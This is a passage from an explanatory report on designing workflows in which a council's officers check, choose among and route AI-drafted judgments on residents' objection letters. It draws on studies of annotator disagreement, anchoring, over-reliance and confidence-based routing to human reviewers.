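People also miss differences in what words mean. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People who saw the same question twice repeated their answer 88% of the time, but two people agreed, on average, 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. They also expected more people to agree with them than did. An officer who writes "reasonable" in a prompt may likewise not suspect that a colleague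 reads it differently.

The format of a prompt can make such differences harder to see. A yes-or-no format limits the answer to one word but leaves the criterion open. On a scale from 1 to 5, two officers can both give a 3 for opposite reasons, or give a 3 and a 4 because they use the scale differently. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to predict disagreement mostly dealt with fixed categories and neglected such scales.

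A fixed list of labels can hide disagreement about where one label ends and the next begins. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) therefore compares the full distribution of people's emotion labels with the model's, not just the most common label.

*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) has a model mark a query as subjective if it invites a value judgment, with words such as "best", "should" or "worth", and gives no criteria. By this test, "Which smartphone is the best right now?" is subjective and a question about a phone's battery capacity is not. Whether a query gives criteria matters more than whether it uses these words. "Which bidder offered the best price?" contains "best" but is a factual question, while "qualified", "reasonable" and "relevant" sound like official standards even when nobody has written the standard down.

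Here are three prompts that a council might use, with rewordings that would expose the dispute:

| Original prompt | What officers might dispute | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Is this objection reasonable? Answer yes or no. | Whether a real hardship is enough, or the writer must also answer the safety case | List each ground the writer gives. Mark it "accepted", "rejected" or "not covered" under the attached policy. |
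| Rate this letter's relevance to the road closure from 1 to 5. | Whether traffic on neighbouring streets counts, and whether complaints about the consultation do | Say whether the letter discusses the closure itself, traffic on other streets, or the consultation. Quote a sentence for each. |
| Label this applicant for the road-safety job "qualified", "partly qualified" or "not qualified". | Whether ten years' experience can replace a degree | Quote the evidence for each requirement in the advert. Give the label twice, with and without counting experience in place of a degree. |

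The reworded prompts ask for the material behind a verdict and show where the verdict depends on a choice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal questions to chatbots, similarly separates requests for a judgment or decision from requests for help in reaching one. Asking for "a good place to start" counts as help because it does not seek a single definitive answer.

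Cheng and colleagues also analysed the chat histories of 52 people and found that participants underestimated how often they had asked for judgments and decisions. A council should review its prompts, since officers may not remember how often they asked for one.

### A pilot with several officers

Since neither a model nor a single officer can reliably spot a contested question, the council needs to test its subtasks on several people:

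1. Split each subtask into questions that need only one judgment. "Is this objection reasonable?" might become "Does the writer describe a specific harm?", "Does the writer mention the accidents?" and "Does the harm outweigh the safety case?"
2. Draw a random sample of letters. Have several officers answer each question separately, without seeing the model's answers or each other's. Include officers from different teams, such as road safety and social care, because colleagues may agree only because they had the same training.
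3. Measure how often they agree, correct for chance, and read the disagreements to find out what caused them.
4. Choose a path for each question.
5. Repeat the pilot when the instruction, the policy, the model or the group of people writing in changes.

The correction in step 3 compares the observed agreement $A_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

With two officers, this is Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups. In the user study by Jain and colleagues, people agreed on 90% of judgments, but alpha was only 0.67. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 70% agreement, since (0.90 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.67.

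Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change the result. If two officers each call 90% of objections reasonable, they will agree on 82% of letters even if they choose at random ($0.9^2+0.1^2$), so an observed agreement of 82% would give a kappa of zero. Kappa can also make good agreement look poor when one answer is rare. If two officers each find a threat in 2% of letters and agree on 97% of all letters, kappa is only 0.23. The council should look at both raw agreement and kappa.

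To choose a path, the council can return to the earlier cost rule, which favours the option path when $dK$ exceeds $c$. The share of letters on which two officers disagree, after removing slips and missing facts, is an estimate of $d$, the chance that another informed officer would have decided differently. With the earlier prices of £50 and £4, the threshold is 8%. Suppose five officers judge 100 letters and the average results for each pair are as follows:

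| Question | Pairs disagree | Kappa | Main cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the writer's postcode? | 1% | 0.99 | Slips | Direct path |
| Does the writer mention the accidents? | 4% | 0.90 | Slips | Direct path |
| Does the writer describe a specific harm? | 12% | 0.75 | Whether "a longer journey" is specific | Clarify the instruction and test again |
| Does the harm outweigh the safety case? | 38% | 0.24 | Different priorities | Option path |
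| Is this draft reply acceptable? | 5% | 0.72 | Slips and a few disputes over tone | Direct path |

For replies, the officers judge whether a draft is acceptable. If each wrote a reply instead, no two would match, and the council would wrongly conclude that replies are contested.

A pilot of this size gives only rough estimates. If two officers disagreed on 12 of 100 letters, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, a range that includes the threshold. Adding officers helps somewhat, but the council may need more letters when a result is close to the threshold.

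The pilot needs several officers because one officer's disagreements with the model can look like model errors. In the more reliably coded political-science studies in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement between models and a human coder was about 0.89 on texts where two other coders agreed and 0.66 on texts where those two disagreed.

The pilot assigns every letter to the same path, although some are easier to judge than others. For example, all five officers might agree that a mild dislike of bollards does not outweigh the safety case. If the pilot finds many easy letters like this, the council can write a rule for them and keep the option path for the rest.

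### Whether the line between objective and subjective exists

An objection to any such scheme is that tasks do not divide into subjective and objective kinds. The blogger andreiski argues in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* that supposedly subjective tasks have standards. People may never agree about free will, but they can recognise that one argument for it is better than another. Supposedly objective tasks also depend on values, since mathematicians decide which theorems are worth proving and historians decide which events matter.

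The council's subtasks can involve both fact and judgment. Extracting a postcode is usually factual, but when a letter gives both a home and a shop address, someone has to decide which one counts. Judging an objection takes opinion, but an officer can still get a fact wrong, such as which road the letter is about. If the council labels the verdict "subjective", officers may stop giving reasons for it. If the postcode is labelled "objective", people may not notice that the choice of address affects which streets appear to oppose the closure.

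The best reply is that the council can route its subtasks without drawing this line. It only needs to know whether the people responsible have settled on a standard for now. Andreiski's distinction between working within norms and working on them fits the two paths well. The direct path applies a standard that officers share, and on the option path they work out what the standard should be. A question can move from one path to the other when the council adopts or reopens a rule.

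Whoever writes the instructions also partly determines how much annotators agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which tell annotators to apply one specific belief, from descriptive ones, which encourage them to give their own. The council could make "reasonable" prescriptive by listing the hardships that count, which could move most verdicts to the direct path.

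People outside the council may still dispute the rule. Suppose the list includes longer journeys to hospital but not journeys to care homes. Officers who follow it will all reject the care-home letter, so the pilot will show perfect agreement, but the letter's writer would still dispute the decision, and so might many other carers. To find this out, the council would have to ask residents about the list as well as test whether officers can apply it.

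## Experiments with people who choose among options or check outputs

When a pilot shows that officers disagree about a question, the council can send that question to the option path. Officers have a real choice there only if the drafts differ in substance and the officers are willing to reject them. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly with stories, medical images and product reviews rather than official decisions.

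### Getting drafts that differ

A developer who runs the same prompt several times often gets the same draft each time. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), five requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same pun about a coffee that got mugged. *PRISM* (2026) calls this mode collapse. After the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the model's answers concentrate on a few familiar meanings.

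Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the human ratings that developers use in this training. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. For answers of equal merit, training on such ratings has the effect of raising the raw model's probabilities to a power and rescaling them:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

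Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the raw model, $\alpha$ is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and $\beta$ is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the raw model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 5, the trained model gives the more common one 88% of the time.

Their remedy, verbalized sampling, asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. The council's prompt might be "Give five assessments of this objection, each with its main reason and its probability." The researchers tested the method on models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the average difference in meaning between a model's answers, as a percentage. People's ratings of the variety are in brackets, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

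| What the prompt requests | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, repeatedly | 11.4 (1.90) | 22.2 (2.74) | 30.0 (1.83) |
| A list of five | 18.3 (2.07) | 29.6 (2.76) | 58.8 (2.93) |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 (2.39) | 34.7 (3.06) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Asking for a list produced most of the gain in the computed scores in every column. People noticed little extra variety in lists of poems and stories until the prompt also requested probabilities. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking only for answers below a certain probability increased variety further. Lists and the basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

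Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also got the most varied answers by asking for all of them in a single prompt. They then tested whether using different models helps. For each request, they collected 50 answers, added up the quality scores of the distinct ones, and divided by the best possible total. On real users' requests, the best of 18 open models scored 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each request would have raised this to 33.0%, but taking half the answers from each of the two best models overall gave only 25.6%. On another set of requests, the two best models together scored 45.6%, slightly less than the 47.0% the best one scored alone. A second model may therefore add little if it is poorly suited to the request.

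Assigning roles to models helps vary the opinions they give, but detailed roles are not reliably better than simple ones. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, gave seven models 100 open-ended questions from real users. The models answered with no role, with a one-sentence occupation such as "You are an elementary school teacher", or with longer descriptions of the same 20 invented people. Yao extracted the opinions in each answer and measured how much they differed in meaning.

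Assigning a one-sentence occupation widened the range of opinions in all seven models, with about 2.5 times the effect of the best low-effort alternative. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or adding an instruction to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation didn't reliably widen the range further, and it narrowed the range in three models. People who compared 42 matched pairs of answers judged the version with demographic detail broader 28.6% of the time and the version with only an occupation broader 38.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the fullest biographies increased the average distance between opinions by only about 12% to 14%.

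Yao found that adding more roles was more useful than describing each one in depth. The roles also need to answer separately. Full biographies increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82% when each role answered follow-up questions alone, but by only 15% when five roles read and discussed each other's answers. Sampling across several languages also widens the range of answers, according to *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026).

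None of these methods guarantees answers with different verdicts. Answers from twenty roles might all call the care-home objection "not reasonable", each for a different reason. The council should also request the strongest case for each verdict, and at least one answer that avoids choosing between them. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), participants faced moral dilemmas with two added options, a compromise and a reframed alternative. They chose one of the added options 60.4% of the time when people had written them and 62.2% of the time when GPT-5 had. For the care-home letter, a compromise might be to acknowledge the hardship and keep the closure, but offer carers a permit.

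Fifteen models faced the same choices. On average, they picked an added option 41.0% of the time when people had written it and 82.0% of the time when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, the council has reason to be wary of letting a model decide which drafts officers see, since it may filter out drafts that people would prefer.

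### Copying, editing and building on drafts

Once officers have drafts, they can copy one, edit one, or use the ideas to write their own answer. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues compared these ways of working in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026). They recruited people online to write very short stories or suggest scientific hypotheses, for example to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. They collected 50 answers to each of eight tasks under each of 11 arrangements, and other people rated the answers for usability and creativity.

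Copying the model's answer improved quality the most and saved the most effort, but made the answers most alike. The researchers generated the copied answers directly from the model, assuming that people would change nothing. Editing a model's draft produced more varied answers than copying, but less varied answers than working alone.

Who wrote the final text also mattered. When people wrote from the model's ideas, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied. When the model wrote from people's ideas, the answers were less varied on both kinds of task. An officer who reads a list of arguments and then writes a reply may therefore contribute more than one who picks a finished reply.

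Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the single model with a mixture of five models playing various roles, which preserved more variety in most arrangements. They changed the models and the roles together, so it's unclear from the experiment how much each contributed.

The loss of variety depends on how many people use the model. If a share $x$ of people use it, the expected difference between two randomly chosen answers is

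$$D(x)=(1-x)^2D_P+x^2D_M+2x(1-x)D_{PM}$$

where $D_P$ is the average difference between two people working alone, $D_M$ is the difference between two people using the model, and $D_{PM}$ is the difference between one of each. Suppose two officers working alone would give different main reasons for a verdict 60% of the time, two officers using the model would differ 20% of the time, and one of each would differ 55% of the time. If half the office uses the model, the figure falls from 60% to 47.5%. If everyone does, it falls to 20%. A trial with a few officers could therefore make the narrowing look mild.

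Earlier experiments also found that AI help made people's work less varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which some story writers had access to plot ideas from a model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a similar result from brainstorming with ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments and found that AI help reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33).

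This narrowing harms the council most while officers are still deciding what "reasonable" means. If they all start from the same few arguments, the council may adopt a rule without hearing objections some of them would otherwise have raised.

### What people see first

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used product reviews to test whether the order of information affects people's judgments. The researchers showed 278 people four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers made some summaries positive and some negative.

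Whichever source came first anchored people's opinions. Reviews had about the same influence in either position, but the AI summary had more influence when it came first. Participants said the reviews were more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. The council should therefore show officers the letter before any summary or draft, and shouldn't rely on asking them whether the drafts changed their minds.

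The position of an option in a list also matters. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared how people and models chose from 48 songs and found that people favoured the early positions far more than most models did. The effect may be smaller for a menu of three drafts, which is much easier to read to the end.

Even a modest preference for the first option can change the result. Suppose 60% of officers would call an objection reasonable if they judged it alone, but 30% of officers take whichever draft comes first. If the "not reasonable" draft always comes first, 58% of officers choose it (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), which reverses the majority. If software shuffles the drafts for each officer, 43% choose "not reasonable" on average, close to the 40% who would do so if they judged the objection alone. Some officers still favour the first draft, but shuffling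 keeps their choices from all favouring the same answer.

A recommendation can influence experts as well. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimates in view. Researchers often measure the influence of such advice with the formula

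$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

If an expert first estimates 40%, the program suggests 60%, and the expert ends at 50%, the weight is 0.5. Moving halfway is reasonable when the advice is independent of the expert's first estimate and equally good.

Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the program's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Accuracy generally improved, but in about 7% of cases, an expert whose own estimate had been right accepted the program's wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger and increased the program's influence. More experienced experts relied on the program less.

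People can also find a model convincing without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may hold firmer views about giving away money than about a stranger's objection to a road closure, so the council can take only limited reassurance from this.

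### Checking a model's answer

On the direct path, an officer checks one answer instead of choosing among several. The best starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

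The researchers report that people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On average, then, using only the better of the two would have given better results.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (0.46), but adding a person made the AI's results worse when the AI was better (−0.54). One experiment used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. On bird pictures, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. This is another reason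 for the council to measure officers' accuracy on each subtask.

Combining people and AI reduced performance on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of answers (−0.27). On creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, the average effect was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

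This contrast matters for the option path because a menu can turn a creation task, such as writing a reply, into a decision task, such as picking one of three replies. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't compare picking a draft with rewriting one, so their results can't show whether a menu causes a loss. They also scored performance against correct answers or measures of quality, and the council has neither for a contested verdict.

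Only three of the pooled experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance, as the council's pipeline does. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could be negative.

#### Confidence and explanations

Across the pooled experiments, neither showing the AI's confidence nor giving explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Newer experiments suggest that the type of help matters. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people became better at following correct suggestions and ignoring wrong ones when they saw how certain the AI was, or when it asked them questions that made them reflect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Links to sources did more to help people distinguish correct suggestions from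 incorrect ones.

The council could show officers the sentence in the letter that supports a topic label, so that they can check the label in seconds. A confidence score based on agreement between samples would not reveal errors that the model repeats in every sample.

Interruptions can help when people trust a system too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made people who rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10 wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong advice). Showing people with low trust a ten-second "AI is thinking" message did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

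#### Giving reasons

Requiring a written reason can have a larger effect. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 129 university students who had written short research proposals. Each student received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four designed to be sound and four to be flawed, for example by citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data. Half the students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to justify each decision.

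Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who gave none. The two groups accepted similar shares of the sound suggestions, 86% with reasons and 81% without. Counting an accepted sound suggestion or a rejected flawed one as correct, giving reasons raised the share of correct decisions from 58% to about 72%. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored 50%, and 31% of those who gave no reasons did this, compared with 16% of those who gave them.

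The improvement came with slower decisions. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions rose from 121 seconds to 297, or from about 15 seconds per suggestion to 37. Many of the reasons students gave were shallow. One student accepted an invented theory because "extra evidence always nice", and some pasted the same reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. A box marked "reason" is therefore not enough, so the council could require officers to quote the passage in the letter that supports their decision.

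Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public answered questions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. When participants saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and members of the public on 76%.

#### Rare errors

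Half of the suggestions in Tao and colleagues' experiment were flawed, but a well-tested direct path might have one error in a hundred. Studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reading letters is a different task, so the size of this effect on the council's officers is uncertain.

A spot-check that finds no errors is less reassuring if officers miss some. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the officer notices only half the errors, the chance that 300 checks reveal at least one falls from 95% to 78%. The council can measure how many errors officers miss by planting known mistakes in the sample and counting how many they catch. It should remove the planted items before estimating the real error rate.

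### From separate judgments to one decision

The option path also needs a way for several officers to reach one decision. One model is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a question separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the others.

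For a contested letter, the council could combine parts of Delphi with the lessons from the experiments:

| Step | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each officer reads the letter and records a verdict before seeing any drafts | Reveal how far the drafts change people's minds | Indirect support from experiments on anchoring |
| Software shuffles the drafts and recommends none | Stop every officer leaning towards the same draft | Experiments show order effects, but in songs and product information |
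| Officers can choose "none of these" and write their own answer | Allow for a missing option | Indirect support from the moral dilemmas |
| Officers write a reason for their choice | Discourage careless acceptance | A randomised experiment with students |
| Two or more officers choose separately | Stop officers copying each other | Delphi |
| They read each other's reasons and discuss them | Find misread facts and unstated criteria | Delphi, with open discussion added |
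| A named person decides if they still disagree | Reach a decision | Adjudication in text labelling |
| The file keeps the votes and the minority's reason | Show that the question was contested | Dissenting opinions in courts |

Recording a first judgment may do more to measure the drafts' influence than to prevent it. Wang and colleagues' participants rated each product before seeing any summary or review, and the next source they saw still influenced them. Rosbach and colleagues' experts also made their own estimates first, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the program's estimates first. Neither experiment can show how much a first judgment protects people. But the council would have a record, so someone could ask why an officer wrote "reasonable" and then approved a "not reasonable" draft.

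An explicit "none of these" option has a similar limit. People in the moral-dilemma experiment readily chose alternatives that someone else had written, but an officer who rejects every draft has to write the reply. A busy officer may accept a mediocre draft to avoid that work. The council could make rejection easier by asking the officer for only a one-line verdict and reason, which the model would then use to draft the full reply.

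Discussion works best after officers have committed to separate answers. People who disagree on an overall judgment often agree on its parts, so officers could start by confirming the facts, such as the extra journey time and the number of accidents, and then discuss how much weight each should have. If the vote moves from 3–2 to 5–0, the file should keep both results, because the two officers who switched may have been persuaded by a better argument or may only have grown tired of arguing.

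If officers still disagree, the adjudicator needs both knowledge of the subject and the authority to set the council's policy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe crowdsourcing workflows that show where several answers could be correct. The council can do the same by sending the minority's reason to whoever reviews the policy.

### Judgment or approval of a menu

If one officer sees three similar drafts, with the model's top-ranked draft first and an "accept" button beside it, the officer on the option path mostly just approves what the model has offered. The officer can disagree, but the experiments on anchoring and over-reliance suggest that many will not, even when they would have reached a different answer alone.

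The path comes closer to human judgment when officers help set the options as well as choose among them. They can add arguments before the model drafts anything, require a case for each verdict, and write the final reasons themselves. This takes longer, so the council should reserve it for questions its pilot has shown to be contested.

None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, but the council can. It could randomly assign 400 contested letters, half to officers who see drafts and half to officers who don't. If officers without drafts call 60% of the objections reasonable and officers with drafts call only 45% reasonable, the gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. That would mean the drafts changed what the council decides, even if every officer felt free to reject them.

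## Routing rules tested on real workloads

Researchers have tested routing rules on product photographs, patient records, parliamentary questions and insurers' websites. Most of these tests used stored cases and no human reviewers. The researchers worked out which cases a rule would have sent to a person, then used a stored label or an assumed accuracy in place of that person's review. This is a fair way to compare two rules, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers assumed about the reviewers.

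### Choosing between two models and a person

The furniture retailer Wayfair requires a photograph to meet all eleven of its rules before it can be a product's main image. Some rules are easy to check, such as "no person" or "no added text", but others need judgment, such as whether the product is the main focus of the picture or whether at least 75% of its front is visible.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for this task that can send a photograph to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with its reasoning mode off, to the same model with reasoning on at a higher cost, or to a person.

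The router is a small neural network that chooses a route before either model has answered. It uses the picture and the product description to predict the chance that the direct model will be right on all eleven rules ($p_d$), the chance that the reasoning model will be right on all of them ($p_r$), and the chance that both will be wrong. It also predicts each model's success on each rule, which helps staff find troublesome rules. Lyu and colleagues trained it on 6,550 photographs labelled by people before the system's launch.

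Each photograph first has to pass an ambiguity gate. The router sends it to a person if the chance that both models are wrong is above one threshold, or if neither model's chance of success reaches another. For the remaining photographs, it uses the reasoning model only when

$$p_r-p_d>\lambda\,\Delta C$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the extra cost of reasoning, and $\lambda$ converts that cost into probability. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.05 and the direct model has a 70% chance of being right. The router uses the reasoning model if that model has a 78% chance of being right, but uses the direct model if the reasoning model's chance is only 73%.

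During training, $\lambda$ rises or falls to keep reasoning within a budget. Lyu and colleagues set the gate's thresholds on another 1,403 photographs, aiming to send fewer than 20% to people. On the 1,405 test photographs, the gate sent 21.7%. A council with a fixed number of officers should allow for small overruns like this.

The gate found difficult photographs much better than chance. Both models were wrong on about 294 of the test photographs, and the gate sent about 155 of these (53%) to people. A random selection of the same size would have included 22% of them. On the photographs that went to people, the reasoning model was right less often than the direct one (33.8% against 39.7%), so more computation would have been a poor substitute for a reviewer.

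### How much of the accuracy comes from reviewers

The router was more accurate overall than either model alone, but barely more accurate than a plain confidence rule. That rule sends a photograph to a person if neither model is confident enough, and otherwise uses the more confident model.

| Method | Sent to people | Accuracy | Reasoning cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the direct model | 0% | 68.0% | 100% |
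| Always the reasoning model | 0% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Always a correct model, if there is one | 0% | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| Plain confidence rule | 20.0% | 82.0% | 55.2% |
| Wayfair's router | 21.7% | 82.8% | 66.2% |

Lyu and colleagues counted every photograph sent to a person as correct. Under that assumption, sending a random 21.7% of photographs to people would give about 76% accuracy (21.7 + 78.3 × 0.69). Choosing the photographs well therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement over using one model for everything. If reviewers were right 90% of the time, the router's accuracy would be 80.6%.

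The router was right on 78.0% of the photographs that no one reviewed and the plain rule on 77.5%, so either one would have given the wrong verdict on more than one in five of them.

The router got about 11 more photographs right than the plain rule, but it also sent about 24 more to people, and each photograph sent to a person counts as correct. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The clearer benefit was that the router saved more reasoning. Lyu and colleagues already had the 6,550 training labels because the company required them before launch, and they caution that their comparison does not show whether it would be worth collecting labels for the router. A council without labels should probably try the plain rule first.

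The same way of counting can make a weak model look useful. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) had four models rate the clarifying questions that a search engine shows its users, such as a choice of places to get a phone repaired. An item went to a person if the models' average stated confidence was low or their confidence scores differed widely. On one task, rating from 1 to 5 how much people would prefer each question, this saved 45% of the human work, and about 77% of the final ratings matched the crowd's. But the researchers used the crowd's stored ratings as the reviewers' answers, so the 55% of items sent to people matched automatically, while only about half of the models' ratings matched. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old, but counting this way would be just as misleading with newer ones.

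The council can avoid this by reporting the accuracy of unreviewed items separately. That figure describes the work that nobody will look at again.

### What happens when reviewers make mistakes

*READY or Not*, from the data company Scale AI, states its assumption about the reviewers' accuracy. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 audit questions about hospital records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record, answered "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and stated its confidence as a percentage.

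The researchers sent answers below a confidence threshold to a hypothetical reviewer, assumed to be right 90% of the time. They chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system and reviewer together qualified at a 76% target only if their results ruled out a true reliability below 76% with 95% confidence.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601). On the council's 1,000 letters, a 9.6-point gap in review rates would mean 96 more reviews, or £384 at £4 each.

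The gap depends on how good the reviewers are. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with five assumptions about reviewers' accuracy:

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | GPT-5.4's review rate | Sonnet 5's review rate | Average over 16 systems and 31 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
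| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 38.9% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs far more when reviewers are right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, each review adds little, so a system has to choose carefully which answers to send for review. A council that has not measured its officers' accuracy can't use these results to predict its review rate, which could vary by a factor of two.

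The assumption also implies that all cases are equally difficult for the reviewer, but the cases a router selects tend to be harder for people too.

The review rate also depends on what counts as success. In 21.9% of the runs, the researchers found a serious fault in how the system had reached its answer, whether or not the answer was right. When they required both a right answer and a sound process, the average review rate rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. This matters for public decisions, where people can challenge how the council reached a verdict as well as the verdict itself.

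### Stated confidence and the kind of answer

A single confidence threshold works best when a given level of confidence means the same thing for every kind of answer, which was not the case in *READY or Not*. The table combines the results of all 16 systems.

| System's verdict | Share that were right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| No | 65.7% | 89.1% |
| Lack of data | 54.4% | 83.9% |
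| Medically ambiguous | 33.6% | 79.7% |

Systems were almost as confident in "no" answers as in "yes" answers, although "no" answers were wrong more than twice as often. The success rate for "medically ambiguous" answers was 52 percentage points lower than for "yes" answers, but confidence was only 10 points lower.

The researchers also tried sending every "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" verdict to the reviewer, regardless of the system's confidence. This slightly reduced the average review rate, from 53.0% to 48.9%, although they had expected it to waste reviews. The kind of verdict evidently carried information about errors that the confidence score lacked. Confidence still helped rank answers within each kind of verdict, so the researchers suggest that using both would work better than either alone. The council could set a separate confidence threshold for each verdict, as Fumera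 and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2000.

Of the four verdicts, "medically ambiguous" comes closest to marking a question as contested, because it applies when the medical evidence leaves the answer open. It was the reference verdict for only 27 of the 750 cases. When a system chose it, the reference verdict was something else two-thirds of the time. The systems may have been wrong in those cases, or the people who set the reference verdicts may have settled questions that other clinicians would have left open. One reference verdict per case is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

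Some systems used too few different confidence values for a threshold to work well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and its review rate was 100% because no lower rate met the researchers' safety margin on the tuning cases. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3, and its confidence scores predicted its errors better. But its review rate was 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold gave much higher reliability than the target required. Before choosing a threshold, the council should check how many different scores its model produces and how many letters share each one.

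A low review rate can also reflect luck on a small test. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, with only 10.9% of cases reviewed. But with 375 test cases, its true reliability could have been as low as 72.5%, so it failed to qualify.

### The same threshold under different prompts

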